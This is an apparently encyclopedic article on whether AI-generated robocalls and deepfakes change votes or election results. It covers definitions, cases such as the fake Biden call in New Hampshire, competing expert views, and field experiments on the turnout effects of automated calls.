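# Whether AI-generated robocalls and synthetic political media change votes or election results

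## What AI robocalls and synthetic political media are, and how an effect on votes is measured

An AI robocall is an automated phone call that delivers its message in an AI-generated voice. It is one kind of synthetic political media, a term that covers images, audio and video about candidates or elections that someone has made or substantially altered with artificial intelligence. Political parties in the United States, India and Indonesia have used such material openly, while pranksters, consultants and foreign states have used it to deceive. People worry mainly that it will affect votes, for example that a fake voice on the phone will keep voters at home or that a fake video will make a candidate lose an election.

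### Calls, clones and fakes

A robocall is any automated call that plays a recorded or computer-generated message, such as a senator's taped appeal to voters. Robocalls are much older than generative AI. In the United States, campaigns may robocall a home landline without consent up to three times in thirty days, but they need prior consent to robocall a mobile, according to *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, a guide from the FCC, the federal telecoms regulator. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024) brought AI-generated voices under the same law, so replacing a recording with an AI voice does not exempt a campaign from these rules. The advocacy group Club for Growth has petitioned the FCC to drop the consent requirement for political calls to mobiles, including calls that use AI voices. Rouzer (2026) opposed the petition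 on consumer-protection grounds in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, published that September while the FCC was taking comments.

A voice clone is AI-generated speech that sounds like a particular person, sometimes made with that person's consent. Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, advertised city hiring events with robocalls in which a clone of his voice spoke Mandarin and Yiddish, languages he does not speak. Fortune (2023) reported that the calls did not disclose the use of AI.

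A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened. Media still counts as a deepfake if the person's words are genuine but the performance is invented. In October 2025 the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans released a video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grinning and repeating "Every day gets better for us". According to WYSO's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), the ad used his real words about the government shutdown, but AI generated the footage of him saying them. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) describes a Texas Senate ad built in the same way, in which the Democrat James Talarico sits at a desk writing out remarks he once made, then takes crayons to an open Bible.

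European law uses a different definition. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, defines a deep fake as an image, recording or video that AI has made or manipulated, that looks or sounds like a real person, thing, place or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This definition is wider in that it covers a fake photograph of a burning polling station with no real person in it, but narrower in that the content must be able to mislead someone. In guidelines issued in July, the European Commission (2026) added that the maker need not intend to deceive, and that the rule excludes plainly impossible scenes, such as elephants driving cars.

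Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheapfake" in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* for misleading media made without AI, using ordinary editing software or none at all. Examples include slowed or speeded footage, lookalikes, and real clips with false captions. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* describes a well-known video of the US politician Nancy Pelosi that someone slowed down to make her seem drunk. VERA Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* reported that AI fakes were growing more frequent ahead of the 2025 Philippine midterm elections, but that fact-checkers still flagged more cheapfakes. If a cheapfake would have done the same damage as an AI fake, using AI added little.

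The political uses range from fraud to ordinary outreach. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a fraudulent call in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to skip their primary. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) describes a similar fraud in Ireland in October 2025. In a fake bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, an AI copy of a real newsreader announced that Connolly had withdrawn, and an AI copy of Connolly confirmed it.

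Other makers disclose that they used AI. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an attack ad for the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania in which a synthetic version of the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, tells viewers that the ad was made with AI and thanks the data centers that made it possible. Satire can lose its label when it is shared. In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He did not mention that its maker had posted it as a parody (Michigan Public, *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*).

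Some candidates use AI to clone their own voices. Indian politicians did this to reach voters across the country's many languages. One of India's largest business messaging operators told WIRED that voters there received more than 50 million voice-clone calls in the two months before the 2024 general election began.

### From exposure to result

Arguments about AI robocalls and synthetic political media tend to confuse six outcomes. Exposure is whether, and how often, a voter sees or hears a message. Belief is what the voter then takes to be true. Opinion is how the voter feels about a candidate, vote choice is whom the voter picks, and turnout is whether the voter votes. The result is who wins. Most of the links between these outcomes are weak, so a fake that affects one may not affect the next.

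View counts don't show how many voters a video reached or whether it persuaded them. Osborne's *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says* reports that the fake Connolly bulletin stayed up for almost twelve hours and drew nearly 30,000 views. Some of those viewers may have watched twice, lived abroad or scrolled past after two seconds. Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* reports a test in which strategists at Harmony Labs made a series of Facebook videos and compared how much engagement each drew with how much it persuaded viewers. The viral videos were not reliably the persuasive ones, and in some instances more views went with less persuasion.

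People who see a clip do not necessarily believe it, either. The account that posted the Connolly bulletin was called RTÉ News AI, so some viewers may have realized the bulletin was fake. An openly artificial ad like the Shapiro one does not depend on viewers thinking the footage is real. If it influences them, it does so through the claim the puppet makes or the ridicule it invites.

Research most clearly shows influence stopping between belief and opinion, though the evidence comes from studies of corrections. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019) showed people fact-checks of statements Donald Trump made in a convention speech and a general election debate. The fact-checks made respondents' beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but did not measurably change their attitudes toward him. Coppock et al. (2023), reviewing earlier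 work, list the same pattern among the field's established findings. Misinformation makes beliefs less accurate and fact-checks make them more accurate, but the effect of fact-checks on attitudes to the politician is "minuscule at best". Presumably people can also acquire a false belief without changing their opinion, but this evidence is indirect. A correction is dry, whereas a fake video of a candidate defacing a Bible is designed to disgust people and might change their feelings without changing their beliefs.

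People's opinion of a candidate can change without changing their vote. Many people think less of a candidate than they did but still prefer that candidate to the alternative. Others had decided how to vote before the message reached them. In a Jaipur bazaar, NPR reporters met a trader named Dilip, whose friends had forwarded him AI memes on WhatsApp, including one that showed the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as a stupid thief. Dilip enjoyed the memes but said he had already decided how to vote, Michigan Public reported.

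A fake can affect turnout without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate. The New Hampshire call asked people to stay home, not to think worse of Biden. This is demobilisation, which means lowering the chance that a person votes at all. The Connolly bulletin could have worked the same way, since a supporter who believed it would have kept a high opinion of her but lost the reason to vote for her. So evidence that fakes barely change opinions does not settle whether they change votes, at least when the fakes lie about the election itself rather than about a candidate. An attack ad can also raise turnout among people who already dislike its target.

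The election result is the most distant outcome, and the hardest to infer an effect from. Connolly won in a landslide a few days after the bulletin, on a turnout that International IDEA gives as 45.8%, slightly higher than in the previous presidential election. Her win shows that the clip did not stop her from winning the presidency, but she could still have lost votes to it without anyone detecting the loss. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, drew a similar distinction about the fakes of the 2024 US campaign. He told NPR that he did not think they had changed the outcome, but that he did think they had affected people's thinking.

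### The arithmetic of votes moved

Most research on persuasion puts a message in front of people and measures what happens to them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on political ads, misinformation and AI propaganda, takes issue with that focus: the total impact of a message depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how much it moves each of them. In its simplest form:

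votes moved = voters × share reached × effect per person reached

Suppose everyone in an electorate of 1,000,000 votes. A fake reaches 5% of them, or 50,000 people, and 1% of those, or 500 people, switch from candidate A to candidate B. The margin between the candidates moves by 1,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B. If the same 500 people stay home instead, A loses 500 votes, B gains none, and the margin moves by 500.

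Whether voters switch candidates or stay home can change who wins a close election. Suppose candidate A would have beaten candidate B by 500,400 votes to 499,600, a lead of 800. If 500 of A's voters switch to B, B wins by 200, but if they stay home, A still wins by 300. Contests this close are rare, and in a landslide neither effect would be noticeable.

The formula is easy to misapply in three ways. First, the effect per person reached is a net average. If a fake leads 600 people to abandon A and 100 others, annoyed by the trick, to rally to A, it has moved 500 votes, not 700. Second, the average must be for the people the fake actually reaches. A message that would sway one undecided voter in a hundred moves no votes to B if everyone who sees it already planned to vote for B, although it might bring a few of them to the polls. Third, the effect must be measured in changed votes, not changed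 beliefs. If 20% of viewers in an experiment believe a fake, that doesn't show that any of them will vote differently.

Because the factors multiply, a persuasive message seen by few people can have less total effect than a mild one seen by many. Allen and colleagues showed this for vaccines in a 2024 study, which *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) summarises. They measured how 130 pieces of vaccine content affected people's intention to get vaccinated, then combined those results with exposure data to predict the effect of 13,206 Facebook links. One piece of misinformation lowered the intention to vaccinate by about 1.5 percentage points on average. But in total, items that fact-checkers had marked as false were predicted to lower it about fifty times less than sceptical content that no fact-checker had flagged, mainly because far more people saw the unflagged content. Some of that content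 was accurate reporting from mainstream outlets. The study concerns vaccination, but the same method can be applied to voting.

### Kinds of evidence

The best way to estimate a message's effect is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to receive the message or not, then compare the two groups. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the message.

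Most deepfake experiments use forced exposure, in which participants must watch or listen to something they might never have encountered otherwise. This design can measure the last term of the equation, the effect per person reached, but not the share reached, which the experimenter has set to 100%. The measured effect can also mislead, because participants usually pay more attention than someone scrolling through a feed, and they often answer questions within minutes, when an election might be weeks away. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that academics and pundits have generally assumed that partisan media's effects fade quickly after one exposure and build up over several. If both assumptions hold, a single viewing in a survey overstates the effect of one early encounter on a vote and understates the effect of a month of repeated exposure.

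Field experiments take place in real campaigns, where many targets never answer the phone. For example, a campaign might robocall a random half of a list of 20,000 voters, and 4,000 of the 10,000 it calls might pick up. Suppose turnout is 50.4% in the called half and 50.0% in the other. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone the campaign tried to reach, including those who never heard the message. If unanswered calls have no effect, the whole gap comes from the 40% who picked up, and the effect per person reached is 0.4 points divided by 40%, or one percentage point. The intention-to-treat effect already accounts for unanswered calls, so multiplying it by the share reached would count them twice.

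Comparing the 4,000 who answered with the half that got no calls would spoil the experiment, because people who pick up the phone may differ from people who don't in age, habits and how often they vote.

With 10,000 people in each group, as in this example, chance alone will often produce a gap of 0.7 points, so the campaign could not distinguish its 0.4-point effect from no effect. It would need roughly a quarter of a million people per group to detect an effect that small reliably. A trial that finds "no significant effect" may therefore have ruled out large effects but not one big enough to matter in a very close race.

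In a natural experiment, something outside the voters' control decides who is exposed, and researchers compare voters who were exposed with voters who were not. For example, dialling software might crash halfway through an alphabetical list, so that voters named Adams get the call and voters named Young do not. Natural experiments involve real votes in real elections, which few laboratory studies can offer. But exposure may not be quite random. Surnames, for instance, are correlated with ethnicity, which is often correlated with party.

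In an observational comparison, researchers compare people who saw something with people who did not, without a lottery or an accident to determine who saw it. They adjust for the differences they can measure, such as age or education, but people also choose which media they consume. *Estimating Fact-Checking's Effect* (2016) explains this problem in connection with fact-checking websites. Readers of those sites may know more about current events because of what they read there, or they may read there because they already follow the news. Similarly, a survey might find that Indians who received memes mocking Gandhi were more likely to vote against him, but the reason could be that, like Dilip, they had friends who sent them and had decided how to vote long before.

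## Three answers to the question and who gives them

Researchers broadly agree that the flood of political deepfakes many experts predicted for 2024, when billions of people could vote, did not come. They disagree about why, and about how far the same will hold in later elections. Sceptics think synthetic media has changed little and will probably continue to change little. Others think it could still decide an election, or that the data are too poor to show that it hasn't already. Some worry less about the fakes than about people doubting genuine recordings because of them.

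### The case that it has changed little

The sceptical argument predates most of the evidence for it. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) answered common fears that generative AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader.

Simon, Altay and Mercier answer the first fear by arguing that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Extra supply raises consumption only if false stories are scarce or people want more of them than they can find, and they argue that neither is true. False stories are already cheap to make and free to read, and most go unnoticed. The people who consume a lot of them have the same access as everyone else, but are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are likewise available online in every country, but are more popular where there is more corruption. A tool that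 produces a million more false stories doesn't make people want more of them or give people more time to read them.

On this view, better quality adds little either. Photoshop has let people forge convincing pictures for decades, yet many producers of misinformation still use crude ones, because a crude picture that supports the right story is good enough. AI can also improve reliable news. People see far more reliable content than misleading content, so Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it raises the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. That comparison covers everything people read and watch, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of a single fake in a single race.

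AI can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost, but targeting is still hard because someone has to get each message to the right voter, which means buying ads and holding accurate data about people. Tailoring may not help much anyway. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an update of the earlier argument, cites experiments in which messages written by the AI model GPT-4 persuaded people, but those tailored to the recipient were not measurably more persuasive than generic ones.

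The update also gives more weight to the source of a message. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger, because people trust the BBC to have checked it, and improving a video with AI doesn't supply that trust. Simon and Altay add that political persuasion is difficult with any tool. In one field experiment they cite, about 1.7 million persuadable American voters were each shown an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. Those were ordinary ads, so the experiment can't show what a shocking fake would do, but it makes large effects from routine AI-made advertising less plausible.

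Simon and Altay argue that if AI content had swayed voters en masse in 2024, polls would have missed in unexpected ways or turnout would have looked odd. This is a fair argument against large effects but not against small ones, since polls often miss by two or three points for ordinary reasons and nobody would spot an extra half a point. Simon and Altay accept this, saying that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones, and that firm conclusions need much better data. The 2023 article states a further limit, which is that most of its evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media.

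Two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, asked the narrower question of whether the political fakes of 2024 needed AI at all. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every case in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Campaigning was the most common non-deceptive use. Candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want better material, not to mislead voters. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his remarks and had a clone of his voice read them to voters.

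For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The estimate never exceeded a few hundred dollars. Many people were already making misleading media by older methods. Someone cut the word "not" from a video in which Rahul Gandhi said that his opponent, Narendra Modi, would not win the Indian election. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 US election, found cheapfakes (misleading media made without AI) seven times as often as AI-generated content.

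The review is good evidence that AI was rarely necessary, but weaker evidence about votes. If a clip that costs $300 to fake by hand sways some voters, the AI version presumably will too. And even if a fake would have been cheap to make without AI, the same person might not have made it that way. A prankster who would never hire a voice actor might spend ten minutes on a voice clone. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the database may be missing many cases, although other trackers were of similar size, such as the German Marshall Fund's, which had 133 entries.

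The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied individual elections as they happened. Its September 2024 report, which Simon and Altay quote, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in that summer's UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had meaningfully affected the results. According to *AI disinformation* (2024), the institute's article in The Strategist, most of the viral AI fakes in the UK came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling.

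In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Sam Stockwell, who led this research, gave Parliament two reasons for the lack of effect. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with other falsehoods, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. People who consumed deepfakes also often already agreed with their message, so the fakes hardened existing divisions rather than winning over undecided voters.

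According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), the Institute found in a later report that volumes of viral AI disinformation were "far higher" in the 2024 US presidential campaign, though it still called them relatively moderate. In *Lessons learned*, Stockwell (2025) wrote that the team had found no evidence of a measurable impact on the US result either, but warned against complacency.

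These counts depend heavily on what the researchers included. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) identified 14 AI cases in France alone between January and July 2024, more than the Institute found in the French and European elections together. DGAP covered a longer period, worked from 482 news articles, and included parody and voter profiling, while the Institute counted only viral disinformation and deepfakes. Neither figure measures how many people were reached, so a fake with five million viewers and one with fifty thousand might each add one to the total.

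### The case that it could decide a contest

Some officials have made strong predictions. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, called AI deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change the course of voters' preferences. Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, quotes the remark as an example of a fear that the evidence from 2024 did not support. A more careful version of the argument is that nobody has good enough data to dismiss the possibility that synthetic media changes results, and that some elections are much more vulnerable than the average. This version does not claim that synthetic media usually changes results.

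Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) make the argument about data in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, a Brookings Institution article that describes their attempt to build a comprehensive archive of AI use in American political communication. Their team at New York University worked with the main association of political consultants, hoping that campaigns would submit material they had made with AI. Very few did, perhaps because voters dislike AI and consultants didn't want to admit to using it. The public could also submit examples, but the university's research assistants collected most of them.

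The researchers built their archive largely by hand. Google and Meta label some political ads as digitally created and keep public archives of political ads. But the label appears only as a small grey line on the ad itself and was missing from the data the researchers exported, so they had to look through the ads one at a time. The platforms had also cut back researchers' access to data on what ordinary users post and see. After months of work, the researchers' archive held 71 examples. Three comparable databases had fewer than 100 each, and a team at Purdue University, which also included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017.

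Brennen and colleagues conclude that declaring 2024 "the AI election that wasn't" is as rash as predicting catastrophe was. The claims they criticise by name include the one in the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". The criticism is strongest against arguments that rely on how few cases have been found. A list of 78 cases, or of 16, includes only what journalists, fact-checkers and researchers noticed. They are likely to notice a fake of a president but may easily miss robocalls that use a cloned voice to reach 3,000 homes in one county.

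Missing data are not evidence of an effect, however. Brennen and colleagues' findings fit the sceptics' picture fairly well. They saw no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the general election, and many of their examples were already famous. They want the ad archives to include a machine-readable field that says whether an ad used AI. This would give a much better count of AI ads, but it would not show whether those ads changed any votes. There is little dispute about the need for better access to platform data, which Stockwell has also called for.

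The other arguments concern elections close enough for a small effect to change the result. In a parliamentary seat that a candidate wins by 200 votes, 101 of the winner's voters switching to the runner-up would reverse the result. A fake could do that without measurably changing national polls. Stockwell told Parliament that future deepfakes might target marginal seats, for example with robocalls in the voice of a candidate or an election official falsely announcing that polling stations are closed.

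A fake could be more dangerous if it is released just before an election. McKenzie (2023), in *Is That Real?*, reported that political experts at the University of Virginia feared operatives would release deepfakes at the last minute to turn an election. A fake that appears the day before the vote leaves journalists little time to debunk it, and any effect it has is less likely to fade before people vote. But it also has only a day to reach them. People who argue that late fakes are more dangerous often point to Slovakia, where a fake recording of a party leader circulated two days before the 2023 election.

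Local races have weaker defences. Stockwell points out that voters may know little about the candidates and be more open to changing their minds, and that fewer fact-checkers and security officials are watching. Brennen and colleagues looked for examples in these races for a similar reason and found a few, including deceptively altered images released by a candidate for governor. Simon and Altay, who are sceptics, concede that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate, though they see no reason why it would do better than authentic content. A candidate for county commissioner may get almost no press coverage, so a fake about that candidate has little to compete with.

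Finally, the tools keep improving. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, reported that they had evolved rapidly since 2024. In elections during 2025, he found attempts to lower turnout using AI and sophisticated fakes that were harder to debunk. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned against assuming that the calm of 2024 would last.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that people have said this before. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared misinformation. In 2023 commentators predicted a deluge when Meta released its model LLaMA. As early as 1912, a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit photographs of people without their consent. This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster. But GPT-2 could not make phone calls, and the record doesn't rule out that future tools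 will be different.

### The case that the damage is to belief in real evidence

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the main harm from AI-made media is "not that people will be duped". He is more worried that bad actors will dismiss something real as another deepfake. He argues that the more artificial media people consume, the harder they find it to tell true from false, and the less they may care.

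The liar's dividend is the benefit a politician gains by calling damaging but genuine evidence fake. It requires only that voters know deepfakes exist, even if none has fooled anyone or depicted that politician. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Axios that people might tire of constant vigilance and start to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

Persily held much the same view before the 2024 elections. His slides for a talk that looked ahead to them, *Democracy and Elections in the Age of AI*, include one headed "Overreaction as the Greater Danger". On it, he names the loss of trust in all media as the greatest risk, ahead of the impact of any single lie, and warns that alarm can draw attention to deepfakes that would otherwise have been harmless. Persily agrees with the sceptics on a good deal, including that technology matters less than the social and political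 forces around it, but unlike them he thinks doubt itself is a serious harm. If he is right, public warnings that a deepfake may swing the next election could make matters worse.

Doubt can harm someone even without a deepfake. During the UK's 2024 general election, people noticed that one candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, and a rumour spread that the candidate did not exist. The candidate was real, and received online abuse, according to Stockwell. Other voters said, to researchers or in posts, that they could not tell whether election material was authentic. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, argues that causing confusion has sometimes become the strategy, with the aim of making people so uncertain that they stop trusting any information.

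Simon and Altay accept that the liar's dividend is real but doubt that AI adds much to it. Politicians have always denied true stories with whatever excuse was available. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about groping women, years before voice clones were common. Simon and Altay argue that the success of such a denial depends mainly on how far people already trust the person making it. They also suggest that people surrounded by fakes may rely more on sources they trust, instead of doubting everything. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who study technology and democracy at Harvard, concluded from the 2024 elections that the feared "death of truth" had not happened, according to Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*. But one year is a short test for a harm that Persily expects to grow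 as people see more artificial media.

Lost trust may also never affect an election result. It changes votes only if a voter who would have abandoned a candidate over a genuine recording decides the recording is fake and stays with the candidate. Persily would presumably count the loss of trust as damage even if it changed no votes.

### Where they part

Persily has given two possible reasons to fear synthetic media, according to Stanford Law School's summary of his remarks. It might be uniquely persuasive, or it might reach people whom other media would not. Much of the disagreement is about the two corresponding numbers, the effect per person reached and the share of voters reached.

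Sceptics expect a fake to persuade each person it reaches about as little as any other political message does. But most of their evidence comes from ordinary ads and written arguments, and a video may work differently. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that watching a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even when they know the footage is synthetic. If so, labels and debunking would protect voters less than people hope. Researchers can test whether video works differently by showing some people the fake and others the same claim in writing.

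Studies of who sees misinformation find that most people see little of it and a small minority see a great deal. Sceptics infer that a typical fake reaches few voters. That is probably true of a post left to spread by itself on social media, but less clearly true of a robocall, because the caller picks the numbers and the people who answer were not looking for misinformation. The sceptics' argument from demand is therefore weaker for calls, although their point about the cost of reaching people still applies.

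Both sides can cite committed voters as evidence. Stockwell found that deepfake audiences often already agreed with the message, which is a strong reason to expect few people to switch candidates. It is a much weaker reason to expect no effect on turnout, because a fake can target committed voters by telling a candidate's supporters to stay at home, as the New Hampshire call did.

People who agree on everything else may still disagree about close races. A sceptic can say that fakes have almost no effect on average, and someone more worried can say that one will eventually decide a race. Both can be right, because with thousands of contests every year, a few will be close enough for a tiny effect to matter. But rain or a candidate's bad answer in the final debate could also decide a race that close, and it would be very hard to show afterwards that the fake had made the difference.

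People still disagree about whether the old pattern holds for newer AI. The counts above describe only 2024, and Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates apply to fixed products such as an image or a recorded call. They note that an impersonator could have recorded the fake Biden message almost as easily. But no impersonator could hold a separate conversation with each of 100,000 voters for a few hundred dollars. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with AI can change people's opinions, but they base their argument on cost. According to a 2025 study they quote, campaigns could still scale up traditional persuasion much more easily than AI persuasion. Cheap AI callers would weaken that argument, though voters would still have to stay on the call.

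## Whether automated calls change turnout or vote choice

Researchers were testing recorded calls in real campaigns long before AI could clone a voice. Most of these experiments found that a recording asking people to vote has little or no effect on turnout. Calls that lie about how to vote might have a larger effect, but nobody seems to have run a randomised test of one in a real election, for ethical and legal reasons. The main evidence on these calls comes from a 2011 scandal in Canada, about which economists and a court reached different conclusions.

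### Honest recorded calls

The day before Texas's Republican primary in March 2006, a recorded call from Governor Rick Perry went to a large share of the state's Republican households. Perry endorsed Don Willett, whom he had appointed to the Texas Supreme Court and who faced a challenger, Steve Smith. Willett's campaign let the political scientists Shaw, Green, Gimpel and Gerber (2012) randomise who got the call. J-PAL's summary of their study, *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, describes two simultaneous experiments on a total of 463,529 Republican voters.

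The two experiments measured different outcomes because public records list who voted but not whom they voted for. To measure vote choice, the researchers picked half of 1,597 precincts at random, had the campaign call every targeted household in them, and compared Willett's margin over Smith in the called and uncalled precincts. To measure turnout more directly, they took 170,927 households in other precincts, had the campaign call a random half, and looked up who voted.

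Perry was overwhelmingly popular with the people who received the call, and few voters follow judicial races closely, so his endorsement had little to compete with. The call reached 85% of its targets, 31% in person and 54% on an answering machine. Turnout was slightly higher with the call and Willett may have done slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Gerber, Green and Shaw (2016) describe both effects as weak in a trial registry entry of the same title.

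Calls in Perry's own voice to his supporters made no measurable difference, and a perfect clone would have sounded the same. A trusted politician's voice, real or cloned, therefore probably adds little to a call that merely asks for a vote.

*The Efficacy of Political Advertising* (Kling and Stratmann, 2016) reports a larger experiment with more favourable results for robocalls. Before the US midterm elections of November 2014, Kling and Stratmann selected 42,000 landline numbers in each of six states. Each household included a likely Republican who had voted in exactly two of the previous four elections, because a reminder probably has little effect on people who always vote or never do. The experiment covered all 539,567 voters registered at those addresses. Each number was randomly assigned to a control group or to calls on one, three or six days, ending on the morning of the election.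 The recordings lasted about 40 seconds, gave the election date and urged people to vote Republican.

In the control group, 48.9% voted. The table shows how turnout in the other groups differed from this, before and after Kling and Stratmann adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics.

| Calls | Difference in turnout (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Difference after adjustment |
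|---|---|---|---|
| One day | +0.22 | −0.22 to 0.66 | −0.14 |
| Three days | +0.65 | 0.20 to 1.09 | +0.69 |
| Six days | +0.08 | −0.36 to 0.52 | +0.43 |
| All called groups | +0.32 | −0.04 to 0.68 | +0.33 |

The last row is about three extra votes per thousand people called, at roughly $9 per extra vote. In the published version of the study, *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls* (2022), Kling and Stratmann conclude that a few extra calls help but too many don't. The sixth call may have annoyed people. But the evidence for this pattern is weak, because the adjustment multiplies the six-day estimate by five and turns the one-day estimate negative.

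There are other reasons for caution. Average income was about $79,700 in the one-day group, $72,200 in the control group and $66,600 in the six-day group, and a lottery among a quarter of a million phone numbers should have produced much closer averages. The called groups had also been half a point more likely than the control group to vote in 2012, two years before anyone called them. That gap is larger than the estimated effect of the calls, and the adjustment does not cover past voting. (In 2010 the control group had been ahead, by 0.3 points.)

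Kling and Stratmann also tried to estimate the effect on people who actually pick up the phone. People who answered in 2014 were already more likely to vote. Of that group, 51.7% had voted in 2010, compared with 46.1% of those who didn't answer. To get a fair comparison, Kling and Stratmann called every household again eight months after the election, with a message about something else, and compared only the people who answered that call. Among them, the three-day calls had raised turnout by 1.03 points. When Kling and Stratmann also compared voters only with others in the same precinct, the estimated effect of all the calls combined rose from about 0.6 points to 4.4. With random assignment, that adjustment should barely change the estimate, so such a large increase is a reason to distrust the higher figure.

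The Texas and 2014 results conflict less than they seem to. Texas voters got one call, and in 2014 one day of calls had no significant effect either. The Texas campaign also called likely primary voters, many of whom would have voted anyway, whereas Kling and Stratmann looked for people who might or might not vote. Kling and Stratmann quote Green and Gerber's pooled estimate from earlier robocall experiments, a gain of 0.113 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.336 to 0.563. The 2014 average of 0.32 falls within that range. Both are intention-to-treat effects, so calling 100,000 people would add 113 votes by the pooled estimate and about 320 by the 2014 average.

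An earlier recorded call had a larger effect. In a 2008 primary, Gerber and colleagues used it to remind people that they had skipped the last primary and that voting records are public. Turnout rose by about two points among the people they reached, according to Kling and Stratmann, but a repeat before that November's presidential election had only a weak effect. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* re-analysed 240 American experiments with mail, canvassing, calls and texts, and found effects 33% to 76% smaller in high-profile elections. A call is therefore more likely to affect turnout in a primary or a local race than in a presidential election.

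Live calls don't always work better than automated ones. In 1998 Gerber and Green had a commercial firm phone voters in West Haven, Connecticut, with a scripted appeal to vote. J-PAL's *Do Phone Calls Increase Voter Turnout in the United States?* reports that people who heard it were no more likely to vote than people who heard an appeal to give blood. Calls from volunteers raise turnout by 2.9 percentage points, according to a Green and Gerber estimate cited by Kling and Stratmann. Volunteers may do better because they have a real conversation with the voter, which some AI callers can now imitate.

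### Persuading people not to vote, and misinforming them

On election day in November 2020, voters in several American states reported automated calls telling them to "stay safe and stay home" or to vote the next day, when it would be too late. Donald Green, a researcher on the Texas trial, told Quartz that get-out-the-vote robocalls "have an almost perfect record of never working", and he doubted that the 2020 calls would keep people from voting.

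Green's argument is stronger for calls that urge people to stay home than for calls that give them the wrong election day. People who get the first kind still know when and where to vote and have to decide not to, and the experiments suggest that people rarely change their plans because of a recorded message. The second kind is procedural deception, which misinforms people about when, where or whether they can vote. Someone who believes such a call may be as determined to vote as ever and still miss the election.

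Barton, in *Keeping Out the Vote*, uses a standard model of voting that helps to separate the two. A person votes if

pB + D > C

where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is how much the person would gain if the preferred candidate won, D is the satisfaction of voting, and C is the cost of voting. Since p is close to zero in a large electorate, the choice depends mainly on whether D exceeds C. A call that tries to persuade people not to vote has to lower D, for example by making voting seem pointless. Procedural deception works on C, which includes the effort of finding out when and where to vote. A person sent to the wrong polling station has to make a second trip, and some will give up. The model fits a false date less neatly, because a voter who believes it hasn't weighed anything up and decided to abstain.

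A persuasive call can therefore deter only people who were already close to staying home, but procedural deception can also stop committed voters. Barton gives several examples that did not involve phones. In Ohio in 2004, voters received letters on fake election-board stationery saying that people who had registered through certain Democratic-leaning groups could not vote. In Philadelphia in 2008, fliers falsely warned that police would arrest people at the polls over outstanding traffic warrants.

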